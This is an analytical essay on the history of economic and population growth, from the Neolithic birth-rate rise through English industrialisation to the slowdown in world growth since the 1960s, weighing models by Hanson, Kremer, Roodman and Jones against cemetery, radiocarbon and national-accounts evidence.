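The best evidence that farming changed people's lives quickly comes from cemeteries. A population with a high birth rate has many young people, so more of its dead are young too. The anthropologist Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel therefore calculated what share of the skeletons aged 5 or over were aged 5 to 19, a ratio described in *A new method for estimating growth and fertility rates using age-at-death ratios*.

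Skeletons suggest that women had more children once farming arrived, a change researchers call the Neolithic demographic transition. In Europe, the share of young skeletons rose by 20 to 30% over 500 to 700 years as farming arrived, according to Mongabay's *New evidence shows abrupt worldwide increase in birth rate during Neolithic period* (2006). Bocquet-Appel and Stephan Naji then found a rise in this share at 60 prehistoric American cemeteries. In *When the world's population took off* (2011), Bocquet-Appel estimated that women had about two more children each. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* gives a much larger estimate for the Levant, at the eastern end of the Mediterranean, where births per woman rose from 4.5 to 10.

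But these cemetery data do not give the death rate, and growth depends on the difference between births and deaths. Zahid and colleagues calculated how small that difference must have been. With the death rates of recent foragers, women need an average of 4.11 births each for the population to grow by 0.04% a year. Raising that to 4.15 doubles the growth rate. The exact numbers depend on the death rates, but growth this slow is extremely sensitive to small changes in births or deaths.

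Two extra births per woman, with no change in deaths, would raise growth to roughly 1.6% a year. The population would double every 43 years and grow several million-fold in a thousand years. Even if the true increase was much smaller, deaths must soon have risen almost as much as births.

*Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* describes Bocquet-Appel's explanation. At first, settled life and a cereal-rich diet allowed women to have more children, and populations grew by 1 to 2% a year. Deaths then rose, especially among infants, because of new diseases, contaminated water and food, shorter breastfeeding, a poorer diet and harder work. Growth stopped once deaths had caught up with births.

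Radiocarbon curves fit the early part of this account fairly well. In *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014) found faster population growth after farming arrived in both cemetery and radiocarbon data, and the two measures were correlated. On the Japanese island of Kyushu, population growth changed markedly about a century after the earliest evidence of rice farming, according to *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models*.

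In most of Europe, the population boom lasted only a few hundred years before numbers fell, according to *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe*. More booms and busts followed, but the overall trend was upward. In the central Mediterranean, the population began to grow 8,100 years ago, peaked 600 years later, and then declined for about a thousand years.

A 2026 study, *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin*, adds evidence of a later collapse. Pollen shows that forest grew back in the Paris Basin between 2900 and 2500 BC, which suggests that people had abandoned fields and pastures. Forests also recovered in Denmark and southern Sweden within a few centuries of those dates. *Tracing long-term demographic changes* disputes the general pattern. It finds no steep fall in population in Central Europe or southern Scandinavia after the first farmers, and a major increase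 around 3000 BC with the plough and the wagon. If that is right, later inventions raised the limit again before the population had fallen far.

Farmers' growth also overstates total population growth if foragers were disappearing at the same time. *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* (2025) models this in Denmark, Japan and Iberia. Foragers began to suffer noticeably when there was only about one farmer for every five to ten foragers.

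This is therefore good evidence that farming raised birth rates and caused local booms, but poor evidence that it caused a lasting rise in growth. *A model of long-term population growth* (2024) reaches a similar view, citing earlier research that found long periods of roughly exponential growth on nearly every continent, whatever people ate. Births and deaths must have moved back towards balance within a few centuries of the change to farming.

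### What a doubling time of 200,000 years hides

If forager populations doubled only every 200,000 years or more, they would hardly have changed in a hundred lifetimes. But Gurven and Davison (2019), in *Periodic catastrophes over human evolutionary history are necessary*, found that twentieth-century hunter-gatherer populations grew by an average of 1.1% a year. At 1% a year, a group of 100 people would reach the world's present population in less than two thousand years. Earlier foragers must therefore have had lower birth rates, higher death rates or repeated disasters.

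Gurven and Davison calculated how severe and frequent the disasters would have to be to stop an average group of foragers from growing. If five times as many children and twenty times as many adults died in a disaster year as in a normal one, such a year would have to come every 21 years. If women had five children each, about one fewer than recent foragers, and death rates were 20% higher, one every 120 years would be enough. They thought a combination of this kind was the most realistic. The evidence for the disasters is indirect, however, since nothing so frequent and severe appears in the recent history of the fastest-growing groups.

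Better records exist for the Sámi of northern Norway and Finland, many of whom still lived by hunting and fishing in the sixteenth century. *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* (Tallavaara and Jørgensen, 2020) uses tax records to follow their numbers for up to two hundred years. The population grew by 1 to 3% a year in good times and then crashed. One crash, between 1645 and 1655, followed rapid growth, and people at the time complained of hunger and a shortage of game.

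Radiocarbon dates would not reveal such swings. Tallavaara and Jørgensen simulated foragers whose population boomed and crashed every 50 to 100 years, drew 5,000 imaginary dates from the simulation, and made the usual curve from them. The curve showed only the long-run average, which depended on how much food the environment produced.

The 0.04% growth rate in Wyoming and Colorado may therefore reflect how fast the limit on population rose, not how fast people multiplied in ordinary years. The limit could have risen for foragers because the climate improved and for farmers because they got more food from their land, so similar growth rates do not show that the causes were the same.

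The long-run average growth rate is also extremely sensitive to the size of the crashes. A population that grows by 1% a year and loses 30% of its people about every 36 years ends up where it started. If each crash kills 29% instead, the population doubles about every 1,750 years, close to the rate that Zahid and colleagues found. If each kills 29.99%, it doubles about every 174,000 years, close to Hanson's foraging rate. In this example, slightly milder crashes are enough to raise growth from the usual foraging rate to something like a farming rate, with no change in how people get their food.

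Much of the slow growth in the world estimates may also come from people spreading into new places. Dow and Reed pointed out that researchers such as Deevey, and McEvedy and Jones, multiplied the area people lived in by the population density of modern foragers, so the estimated total rose as people settled new continents, even if no region became more crowded. Dow and Reed found little sign of steady growth within particular regions before farming. They concluded that growth was typically centred on zero, because populations often stayed level for thousands of years or rose and fell with the climate.

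A doubling time of over 200,000 years thus describes only how little the total changed between two very distant dates.

### What this means for the three readings

Hanson's account requires foragers to have grown steadily but very slowly until farmers began to grow much faster. The curve for Wyoming and Colorado is good evidence that long-run growth could be steady, since the population usually stayed within a factor of 1.5 of an exponential trend for 7,000 years. But these people were foragers, and they grew at close to a farming rate thousands of years before farming becomes dominant in Hanson's model. He could instead date the new growth mode from the end of the Ice Age, which would keep the jump in growth but no longer make farming its cause.

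Kremer's and Roodman's models imply that growth rose as the population got larger, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence from North America. Growth of 0.05% a year from 13,000 to 800 years ago would have multiplied the continent's population about 450 times. With Roodman's B of 0.55, the growth rate should then have risen almost thirtyfold. Even if growth averaged only 0.02%, the rate should have risen about fourfold. Yet Zahid and colleagues reported no strong, lasting change in the continent's growth rate, even when farming began. Defenders of the models can reply that scattered bands hardly shared ideas across a continent, and that radiocarbon curves are too crude to rule out a gradual acceleration.

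*Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* (2024) offers some support for Kremer's theory of a feedback between population and new ideas. In most of the farming societies it reviews, population grew after people adopted new methods such as irrigation or metalworking. This is good evidence that new ideas allowed more people to live, but Kremer's theory also requires that larger populations produced new ideas faster.

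Garfinkel's single break is the easiest of the three to reconcile with the radiocarbon evidence. On this view, farming raised the limit on population without starting a lasting acceleration. The higher growth in written estimates after 3000 BC fits this view poorly, though those estimates are weak. But if Garfinkel is right, he cannot count farming as a jump in growth when estimating the odds of another one. Hanson, too, would have only the Industrial Revolution to judge how large the next jump might be.

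## How growth accelerated between 1500 and 1913

The rise of industry is much better documented than the spread of farming, especially in England. In Maddison's figures, growth in world output accelerated in stages. The table splits this growth into average yearly growth in population and in income per person.

| Period | Output | Population | Income per person | Doubling time of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
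| 1500–1820 | 0.32% | 0.27% | 0.05% | 215 years |
| 1820–1870 | 0.93% | 0.40% | 0.53% | 75 years |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 33 years |

Most of the growth before 1820 came from larger numbers of people, but after 1870 more than three-fifths came from each person producing more.

Growth varied considerably within the 320-year average. In Kremer's figures, world population grew by 0.25% a year in the sixteenth century, 0.11% in the seventeenth, 0.39% in the eighteenth and 0.59% in the nineteenth. Jones linked the weak seventeenth century to the Thirty Years' War, the Manchu conquest of China and the destruction of Native American populations. Growth in income per person accelerated later than population growth. Jones's world average, in 1985 dollars, rose from $619 in 1750 to $731 in 1850 and $1,764 in 1950, growing by 0.17% a year in the first century and 0.88% in the second.

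GGDC's *The Maddison Project* (2024), an announcement of the Groningen centre's latest data, dates the start of the world's acceleration to after 1820, with only pockets of growth before. That fits income per person, but total output was already growing faster in the eighteenth century because population was growing faster too. By 1820, total output was higher than in 95% of Roodman's simulations.

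### England's output since 1270

Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2010), in *British Economic Growth, 1270-1870*, added up what English farms, workshops and traders produced. For farming, they multiplied the area under each crop by its yield, and the number of animals by the milk, meat and wool each gave. Their sources were manorial accounts for the Middle Ages, inventories of dead farmers' goods for the early modern period, and farm accounts after that. For industry and services, they used any surviving figures, including those for tin, iron, coal, new book titles, shipping and government revenue.

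The table gives their yearly growth rates between ten-year averages, for England up to the 1690s and Great Britain from 1700.

| Period | Output | Population | Income per person | Doubling time of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1480s–1550s | 0.47% | 0.54% | −0.07% | 148 years |
| 1550s–1600s | 0.79% | 0.67% | 0.12% | 88 years |
| 1600s–1650s | 0.50% | 0.45% | 0.05% | 139 years |
| 1650s–1690s | 0.48% | −0.08% | 0.57% | 145 years |
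| 1700s–1760s | 0.52% | 0.31% | 0.21% | 134 years |
| 1760s–1780s | 0.89% | 0.68% | 0.20% | 78 years |
| 1780s–1800s | 1.66% | 1.10% | 0.56% | 42 years |
| 1800s–1830s | 1.86% | 1.44% | 0.42% | 38 years |
| 1830s–1860s | 2.40% | 1.21% | 1.20% | 29 years |

Output grew about as fast in the seventeenth century as in the first half of the eighteenth. The lasting acceleration began around 1760, and income per person did not grow by 1% a year until after 1830.

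Income per person in England roughly doubled between 1270 and 1700 (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2015). Most of the rise came after the Black Death and after 1650, when population was falling. That timing fits Malthus's theory, but England in 1700 had more people than at its medieval peak and about twice the income per person. Broadberry and colleagues partly credited London, whose demand for food encouraged farmers to produce more. In that case a larger population raised incomes, the opposite of what Malthus expected.

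Walther Hoffmann's older index of British industry had shown a much sharper take-off. He had figures for industries that made up only 56% of industrial output, and he scaled them all up to cover the rest. This nearly doubled the weight of cotton and iron, which grew far faster than other industries. Later historians scaled up only the other industries, and their estimates showed a more gradual take-off.

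### When productivity began to grow

Output can grow because there are more workers, so output alone is not enough to tell when people learned to produce more from the same resources. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) estimates when this happened in England, using wages and population from 1250 to 1870.

1. When land is fixed, wages fall as population grows. In logarithms,

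   w = constant + a − α · l

The real wage depends on productivity and the number of workers, and α measures how strongly extra workers lower the wage. The Black Death changed the population for reasons unrelated to wages or technology, so comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gives an estimate of α. That estimate is 0.70, so a 1% fall in population raised wages by about 0.7%. Any change in wages that population does not explain then counts as a change in productivity.

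In 1630, England had almost the same population and the same real wage as in 1300, so productivity can hardly have risen in between. After that, population and wages began to rise together, which requires higher productivity.

They repeated the estimate with more detailed models. The table gives productivity growth per decade.

| Version | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | From 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
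| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| With capital added | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| With land also mattering less after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

They preferred the last version, which allows for coal replacing energy from plants and animals. In it, a 1% increase in land would have raised output by 0.54% before 1760 but by only 0.29% in 1860. Growth counted as productivity growth in the simpler versions then comes from escaping the limits of land. That escape raised output either way, so the difference is partly a matter of labels when judging how much the economy sped up. But the choice of version determines whether estimated productivity growth rose about two and a half times after 1800 or more than five times.

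The date of 1600 is also uncertain, although Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) kept it in the published version. The simplest model gives a 60% probability that growth began before 1640 and a 73% probability that it began before 1680. The estimate of zero growth before then doesn't rule out very slow growth. Kremer's population figures for 1200 to 1500 imply that productivity grew about 0.4% a decade, which is well within the estimate's margin of error.

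England's productivity growth after 1600 is harder to fit into Kremer's theory. World population rose by about half between 1300 and 1600, so under the theory, productivity growth should also have risen by about half, from 0.4% to 0.6% a decade. The preferred estimate for England after 1600 is 2% a decade, with a range of 1% to 4%. England is only one country, and Kremer's theory is about the whole world, but something other than population size must have contributed to the faster growth there.

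The two English studies also disagree about the period before 1650. In Broadberry and colleagues' figures, income per person was about a third higher in 1650 than in 1300, even though the population was larger. In Bouscasse and colleagues' data, the daily wage in 1650 was only back to its 1300 level. More days of work a year may explain part of the gap. The choice of wage series also matters, because Bouscasse and colleagues used Gregory Clark's, whereas Broadberry and colleagues' output figures follow the economic historian Robert Allen's more closely until the mid-eighteenth century. Bouscasse and colleagues tried Allen's wages only from 1770 onwards, so they did not test whether his earlier wages would change their starting date for growth.

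### A small fast sector in a large slow economy

World growth can speed up gradually even if growth in one place jumps overnight. When an economy has a fast and a slow part,

total growth = slow rate + fast part's share × (fast rate − slow rate)

Suppose a region with 1% of world output starts to grow at 3% a year, while the rest of the world continues at 0.3%.

| Years after the jump | Fast region's share of output | World growth per year |
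|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.33% |
| 50 | 4% | 0.40% |
| 100 | 13% | 0.64% |
| 150 | 35% | 1.25% |
| 200 | 67% | 2.1% |
| 250 | 89% | 2.7% |

During the first century, the fast region grows 19-fold, but world growth rises by only about 0.3 percentage points. The region reaches half of world output in year 173. Its share takes about 165 years to rise from 10% to 90%, although its growth rate changes only once.

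Britain's economy was small relative to the world's when it industrialised. At the British average of $2,140 a head, England's 9 million people produced about 3% of De Long's world total for 1800. British growth rose from 0.9% to 1.7% a year in the 1780s. For an economy of England's size, that rise adds roughly 0.02 percentage points to world growth, too little to show up in any historical estimate.

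Growth in English energy use sped up between 1560 and 1850, partly because coal, which grew faster than the other sources combined, became a larger share of the total. Estimates by the historian E. A. Wrigley, reproduced by Bouscasse and colleagues, put coal at 11% of the energy used in England and Wales in 1560 and 92% in 1850. Over that period, coal use grew by an average of 1.9% a year and all other sources together by 0.3%. Growth in total energy use rose from 0.7% a year before 1700 to 2.6% between 1800 and 1850. Coal's own growth also sped up, from 1.8% to 2.9% a year.

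A smooth curve for world output is therefore no evidence for or against a sharp break in Britain, because such a break and gradual change everywhere could both produce the same curve.

The example also grows too slowly to match what happened. If the fast region had 1% of output in 1760, world growth would average only about 1% a year between 1870 and 1913, half the actual rate. Actual growth was probably faster because other countries copied British methods, so the fast region expanded by adding countries as well as through its own growth. Hanson's sum of exponentials had the opposite problem until he added the 58-year term.

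### Crops from the Americas and overseas trade

The faster growth of the eighteenth century cannot have come mainly from factories. World population rose by about 290 million in Kremer's figures, and England accounted for less than 4 million of that increase. The maize and potatoes that Garfinkel mentioned are a plausible cause.

The effect is hard to see in England, where Broadberry and colleagues found that potatoes covered less than 2% of sown land in 1800 and made up about 3% of the value of farm output. But by their figures, an acre yielded 150 bushels of potatoes, compared with 19 of wheat. Although potatoes are mostly water, an acre of them still produced nearly twice as much food energy as an acre of wheat. The crop could therefore matter far more in places that came to depend on it, such as Ireland.

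If new crops explain much of the eighteenth-century rise, the case for one continuous acceleration is weaker, because what looks like a single trend would have two separate causes.

Trade fits the English dates better. London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670, probably because international trade grew rapidly. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argued that Atlantic trade enriched merchants, who then demanded secure property rights and won them through the Civil War of the 1640s and the Glorious Revolution of 1688.

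Bouscasse and colleagues thought their results supported the first half of this account, since growth came before the political changes. They found no large jump afterwards. In their simplest model, productivity grew by 3.2% a decade from 1600 to 1640, 4.2% from 1640 to 1680 and 4.5% from 1680 to 1810. These results are strong evidence against the idea that the Glorious Revolution started English growth, though secure property rights may have helped it last. They are weaker evidence that trade started it, because printing, rising literacy, the sale of monastery land and the arrival of skilled refugees also came at about the right time.

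### Coal, high wages and science

Allen's explanation, as Bouscasse and colleagues summarise it, is that inventing machines paid better in eighteenth-century Britain than anywhere else because wages were high and coal was cheap. A spinning machine that replaced workers, or a steam engine that burned a lot of coal, could therefore save money in Britain even if it would have lost money elsewhere.

Broadberry and colleagues' comparison of incomes shows why Allen's explanation needs both conditions. In 1700, income per person was higher in Holland ($2,105) than in England ($1,568), so Holland should have industrialised first if high incomes had been enough. But Holland had no coal industry comparable to England's. Coal already supplied half the energy used in England and Wales by 1700, long before most factories had steam engines. Garfinkel's remark that coal mattered little before the nineteenth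 century is therefore wrong about England, though it may be true of the world as a whole.

In Allen's account, industrial growth was partly a continuation of earlier growth and partly a break from it. Earlier growth in trade and towns created the high wages and the mines that made the new machines worth inventing. The machines then removed a limit that had constrained all earlier growth.

Bouscasse and colleagues estimated how much that limit mattered for living standards. As in Kremer's full model, steady productivity growth can keep wages above their old level. The long-run wage depends on

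log of wage = μ / (α · γ) + constant

where μ is productivity growth per decade, α is now the importance of land in production, and γ is how strongly population growth responds to income. They found that γ was small, at most about 0.09. With land as important as it was before industry, productivity growth of 6% a decade would eventually make wages four times as high as they would be without any growth. With land as unimportant as it was in 1860, the same growth would make them about twenty times as high.

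This is good evidence that modern incomes came from a structural change and not just from faster invention. However, the change was fairly gradual. The importance of land fell by about half in a century, whereas in Hansen and Prescott's simulation farming almost disappears in that time.

The case for science is harder to test. The historians Joel Mokyr and Deirdre McCloskey have argued that growth began when people came to believe they could improve their condition, which in Mokyr's account meant through reason and science. Literacy rose and book prices fell in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, which roughly fits their argument. But a change in beliefs has no clear starting date, so almost any date for the start of growth could be made to fit.

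### Was an industrial revolution inevitable?

Jones built a model to see how much the timing depended on rewards for invention. People divide their time between working and raising children, land is fixed, and some workers look for new ideas. The number of new ideas each year is

new ideas = δ · (π · L)^λ · A^φ

Here L is the total amount of work people do and A is the stock of existing ideas. π is the fraction of output paid to inventors and, in the model, also the fraction of workers who become inventors. The constant δ sets how productive inventors are. Apart from π, this rule is much like the general one Kremer considered. Jones set λ, which allows for duplicated work, to 0.75 and φ, the effect of existing ideas, to 0.5.

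Living standards eventually take off if ideas raise output fast enough to overcome the shortage of land. With π fixed at 0.5%, the simulated economy stagnated for thousands of years and then industrialised at roughly the right time. In that sense, an industrial revolution was inevitable, at least for the range of values considered.

The simulation produced too many people, so Jones next let π vary to match Kremer's population figures. When population grew too slowly for even a constant stock of ideas, he also lowered productivity, as a war or famine might. In the resulting simulation, the world produced about 110,000 times as many ideas a year in the twentieth century as it had before 10,000 BC. A larger population accounts for a factor of 108, help from earlier ideas for a factor of 4, and higher pay for inventors for a factor of 245.

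He then asked what would have happened if π had stayed at its nineteenth-century value of 0.4% instead of rising to 5%. In that scenario, the take-off came more than 300 years later.

This is weaker evidence about patents and property rights than it seems, because Jones had no historical data on π. He assumed the 5% and calculated the earlier values from population, so any error in Kremer's table appears as a change in incentives. Some of the values are very hard to believe, since they imply that nobody had a new idea between 500 BC and AD 600 and that rewards for inventors fell by half between the eighteenth century and the nineteenth. Simulated income per person also rises by only 8% in the nineteenth century, so the delay mainly affects twentieth-century growth. The more convincing result is that other conditions can move the date of a take-off by centuries, even when a feedback between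 people and ideas makes it certain to happen.

### How long the transition took

The length of the transition depends on the start and end dates chosen. World growth was above its medieval average in the sixteenth century, fell in the seventeenth, and rose from about 1700, so either 1500 or 1700 is a reasonable start. Between 1870 and 1913, world output grew 2.1% a year. In Britain, most of the change took place between the 1760s and the 1830s.

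The table compares each length with the doubling time of output before the transition began. For the world before 1500, the lower figure comes from Roodman's data and the higher one from De Long's.

| Transition | Length | Earlier doubling time | Length in old doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 1500 to 1913 | 413 years | 410 to 680 years | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| World, 1700 to 1913 | 213 years | 260 years | 0.8 |
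| Britain, 1760s to 1830s | about 70 years | 134 years | 0.5 |

The transition therefore took between about half the old doubling time and all of it. World growth rose again after 1950, and extending the transition to 1960 would raise the two world figures to between 0.7 and 1.1 times the old doubling time. At De Long's rate for the five centuries before 1500, world output would not have doubled until about 2180, but by 1900 it had already grown more than ninefold.

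## Why the acceleration stopped after the 1960s

After two world wars and a depression, world growth rose to a rate not reached before or since. The table gives averages from Maddison's and Roodman's figures.

| Decade | Growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 4.7% | 15 years |
| 1960s | 5.0% | 14 years |
| 1970s | 3.8% | 19 years |
| 1980s | 3.1% | 23 years |
| 1990s | 3.1% | 23 years |
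| 2000s | 3.8% | 19 years |
| 2010–2019 | 3.6% | 20 years |

The doubling of output that ended in 1970 took about 15 years. The next two took about 20 years each, though on the older pattern they should have been shorter. AI Impacts estimated from De Long's figures that each doubling of output had raised the percentage growth rate by roughly 40 to 70%. Output grew more than fivefold between 1970 and 2019, so if that pattern had continued, growth would have risen from 5% a year to between 11 and 18%.

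World population growth peaked at about the same time, reaching about 2.1% a year in 1968, and is now below 1%. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska, 2025) found that a hyperbola like von Foerster's fits population from about 1680 to 1966, and that population has since risen roughly linearly. The world has added an average of about 82 million people a year since 1970, which is 2.2% of the 1970 population but only 1% of today's.

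Output growth slowed partly because population growth slowed. Between the 1960s and the 2010s, output growth fell by 1.4 percentage points and population growth fell by about 0.9. Growth in income per person also fell, from about 3% a year to 2.5%, whereas it would have had to rise for output growth to keep accelerating.

### How fast output doubles now

The current doubling time depends on how economists add up countries' output. Purchasing-power figures, such as Maddison's, adjust for differences in living costs. Without that adjustment, poor countries' economies look smaller, as they do in figures converted at market exchange rates.

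The International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2026) published world growth figures in April using both purchasing power and market exchange rates. ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports the IMF's newer purchasing-power figures, from October. CBA Newsroom's *World Bank expects weakest global growth since pandemic* (2026) reports the World Bank's latest forecast, published in June, which uses market exchange rates for its headline figure.

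| Measure | Growth in 2025 | Doubling time | Forecast for 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, purchasing power | 3.5% | 20.1 years | 3.1% | 22.7 years |
| IMF, market exchange rates | 2.9% | 24.2 years | 2.6% | 27.0 years |
| World Bank | 2.9% | 24.2 years | 2.5% | 28.1 years |

The two IMF measures differ because poorer countries are growing faster. In the April figures, advanced economies grew by 1.9% in 2025 and the rest by more than 4%. Judging by the published totals, the poorer group makes up about 60% of the world economy by purchasing power but only about 40% at market rates. The purchasing-power rate is the right one to compare with Maddison's figures.

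The 2026 forecasts are a poor guide to the trend because the war in the Middle East has lowered them. Without it, the IMF would have forecast 3.4% growth. But the decade as a whole also looks slow. The World Bank (2025) expected world growth in the 2020s to average 2.5% at market rates, and in January the World Bank (2026) still called this the weakest decade "since the 1960s". The comparison starts with the 1960s, which were the fastest decade on record. Macrobond's *The sluggish 2020s extend a multi-decade plateau in global growth* adds that the 1990s were only slightly better than the 2020s, possibly because the former communist economies had shrunk so much. "Plateau" seems a fair word for the past fifty years, with a recent dip that could still be temporary.

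### The richest countries and the rest

World growth combines two processes that need separate explanations. The richest countries can grow only as fast as people find better ways of doing things. Poorer countries can also copy methods that rich countries already use, which is why Japan could grow by more than 9% a year after 1950.

Economists usually use the United States to represent the frontier, meaning the leading economies. Its growth has not accelerated since 1900. The table uses data from Crestmont Research's *GDP-Real Growth by Decade* (2025).

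| Period | US output | US population | Output per person | Doubling time of output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1949 | 3.3% | 1.4% | 1.9% | 37 years |
| 1950–1999 | 3.6% | 1.3% | 2.4% | 29 years |
| 2000–2024 | 2.2% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 50 years |

American growth per person averaged 2.0% a year over the whole period. It was only roughly steady, ranging from 0.2% a year in the 1930s to 4.2% in the 1940s, and it has been clearly slower in the last quarter-century. Coefficient Giving also notes that the trend looks less regular in England and Western Europe. Still, the American figures show no increase like the one in world growth, which rose from 2.1% a year before 1913 to 5% in the 1960s.

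Most of that later rise must therefore have come from countries catching up, helped by fast population growth in the poorer ones. Catch-up still accounts for most of world growth. Emerging and developing economies produced 60% of world output in 2025 and grew by 4.5%, so they contributed 2.7 of the 3.5 percentage points of world growth.

Poorer countries are also catching up more slowly. The World Bank puts average growth in developing economies at 5.9% a year in the 2000s, 5.1% in the 2010s and 3.7% so far in the 2020s. Nearly half of these economies have not narrowed the income gap with the richest countries since 2019, according to Fortune (2026). Even countries that do catch up grow more slowly as the gap closes. If every country grew at 2% a year, as the advanced economies do now, world output would take 35 years to double.

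Growth at the frontier stopped accelerating around 1900, but world growth kept rising until the 1960s because industry was still spreading.

### How falling birth rates broke the feedback

Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving gives the most common explanation of the earlier date:

1. For most of history, higher output fed more people. More people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output again.
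2. From about 1880, people in the richer countries had fewer children as their incomes rose. Extra output then raised living standards without adding future inventors.
3. Output could still pay for machines and buildings. But if the number of workers and the technology stay the same, each new machine adds less than the one before, because the workers already have their hands full.
4. Technology kept improving, but output no longer determined how many people there were to improve it. Growth settled at a roughly constant rate.

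The factory formula in Hansen and Prescott's model shows how much the third step matters. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises it by only 32%.

In poorer countries, death rates fell well before birth rates did, so their populations grew faster than ever in the middle of the twentieth century. This is why the growth rate of world population peaked long after Western families had begun to shrink.

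The feedback could not have continued at full strength for much longer, even if families had stayed large. To match von Foerster's formula, the population would have had to grow faster by the 1990s than even European settlers in the Americas had managed with plenty of land, and women would soon have had to bear more children than is physically possible. Smaller families ended the acceleration perhaps a few decades early.

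### Scott Alexander's essay and the replies

The blogger Scott Alexander wrote a popular version of this argument in 2019, drawing on conversations with Christiano. He plotted the doubling time of world output against the years left until 2020, with both axes logarithmic. The points lay close to a straight line that implied infinite growth in the early twenty-first century. Around 1960 they left the line, and doubling times stopped falling.

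Alexander saw no Industrial Revolution in the graph. He suggested that industry had kept growth on its old path, but that the gains now went to higher incomes instead of larger populations. Machines made up for some of the missing workers, but "tractors can't invent things". The acceleration ended once societies could no longer turn money into more researchers by feeding more people. He thought AI might make it possible to turn money into more research again.

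One commenter objected that counting back from 2020 was arbitrary and strongly affected the recent points. Counting back from 2050 or 2100 bunches them together, and a straight line then passes close to most of them. Alexander replied that Christiano had drawn a version with the size of the economy on the horizontal axis, which needs no end date, and that it showed the same bend. That answers the objection as far as the halt in acceleration is concerned, and the halt is also visible in the growth rates themselves.

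The same commenter noticed that Alexander had left out data from around AD 1 and the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, along with periods when output fell. This is a more serious problem, because growth slows in the first millennium AD in De Long's figures, so the line is less straight than it looked. The essay provides much stronger evidence that something changed in the 1960s than that one trend had held since ancient Egypt.

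Other readers questioned the link between people and ideas. One thought that progress on a hard problem might depend on the most capable person working on it, but conceded that a larger population has more such people and can work on more problems. Another suggested that the easy discoveries ran out around 1960.

Falling births also affected the labour force too late to explain the slowdown in world output growth in the 1970s. A child born in 1968, when population growth peaked, turned 20 in 1988, so the labour force was still growing quickly when the slowdown began. The end of rapid catch-up in Western Europe and Japan and the oil shock of 1973 fit the timing better. Falling births can, however, explain why growth did not start accelerating again afterwards.

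The world did not run short of researchers either. Alexander mentioned that a growing share of people had gone into research, and their numbers rose throughout the period when growth failed to speed up.

### Why steady growth needs ever more researchers

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues measured how much research it takes to sustain growth. They estimated research effort by dividing US research spending by the wages of skilled workers. By this measure, research effort had grown more than twentyfold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had not risen. The growth produced by a given amount of research halved about every 13 years.

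For decades, manufacturers doubled the number of components on a computer chip about every two years, but keeping up that pace eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

Jones's rule for new ideas, the one in his model of the Industrial Revolution, explains how growth can stay constant while research expands so much. With R for the number of researchers, A for the level of technology, λ for duplicated work and φ for the effect of existing ideas, the rule gives this growth rate of technology:

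g = δ · R^λ / A^(1−φ)

When φ is below 1, the bottom of this fraction rises as technology improves. Growth stays constant only if the top rises equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, that means λ · n = (1 − φ) · g, or

g = λ · n / (1 − φ)

Steady growth in technology therefore requires steady growth in the number of researchers, not just a constant number. For growth to accelerate, the number of researchers has to grow at an ever faster rate, as population did when higher output still led to more people. Growth stopped accelerating after the 1960s, even though research expanded quickly, because research expanded at a fairly steady rate, which in the formula produces steady growth.

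Roodman concluded from the work of Bloom and colleagues that each 1% improvement in technology reduces the further improvement from a given research budget by about 3%. If researchers don't duplicate each other's work, so that λ is 1, this means 1 − φ is 3 and technology grows a third as fast as the number of researchers. Research effort growing by 4% a year then produces growth in technology of 1.3% a year. If research effort grew by only 1% a year, growth in technology would fall towards 0.3%. If research effort stopped growing, the growth rate of technology would halve in about 25 years and halve again in another 50.

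Research can expand because the population grows or because a larger share of people do it, but that share cannot rise forever. Slower population growth will therefore probably mean slower growth in research, which is why Coefficient Giving considers stagnation highly plausible this century. Large countries such as China and India could delay stagnation for decades by training more scientists. But on this account, the steady growth of the past century depended on an expansion of research that cannot continue forever. Most of the long-range forecasts that Davidson examined don't account for this limit because they assume that technology improves at a constant rate.

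The weak part of the evidence is the measure of ideas. Bloom and colleagues' economy-wide result uses productivity growth, which also depends on competition, regulation and how quickly firms adopt others' inventions. Teresa Fort and colleagues used patents instead, following American firms over 46 years in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025). They found that patents per researcher had risen, that the link between patents and firms' growth had been fairly stable, and that the decline was in growth unrelated to patents.

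If that is right, the slowdown has more to do with the rest of the economy than with research. Patents are also an imperfect count of ideas, since firms can file more of them for legal reasons. The chip result doesn't depend on either measure, but chips are one industry and others could differ. It seems safe to conclude that much more research has not produced faster growth, but the reason is less certain.

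### A steady rate, a pause or the end of a transition

Hanson's theory of growth modes predicts constant growth between transitions, and a mode that doubles output about every 20 years fits the period since 1970 well. But his own formula has the world economy growing by almost 6% a year around 2019 and still speeding up, when the actual rate was below 4%, or a little over 4% with De Long's allowance for new goods. To keep the theory, Hanson would have to treat the 1950s and 1960s as a temporary burst of recovery and catch-up, and accept a much slower industrial mode.

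Kremer's theory fits the slowdown better than the simple hyperbola often associated with it, because his full model already included rich people having fewer children. But with smaller families, the model supports a forecast of explosive growth only if something replaces the people who are not born.

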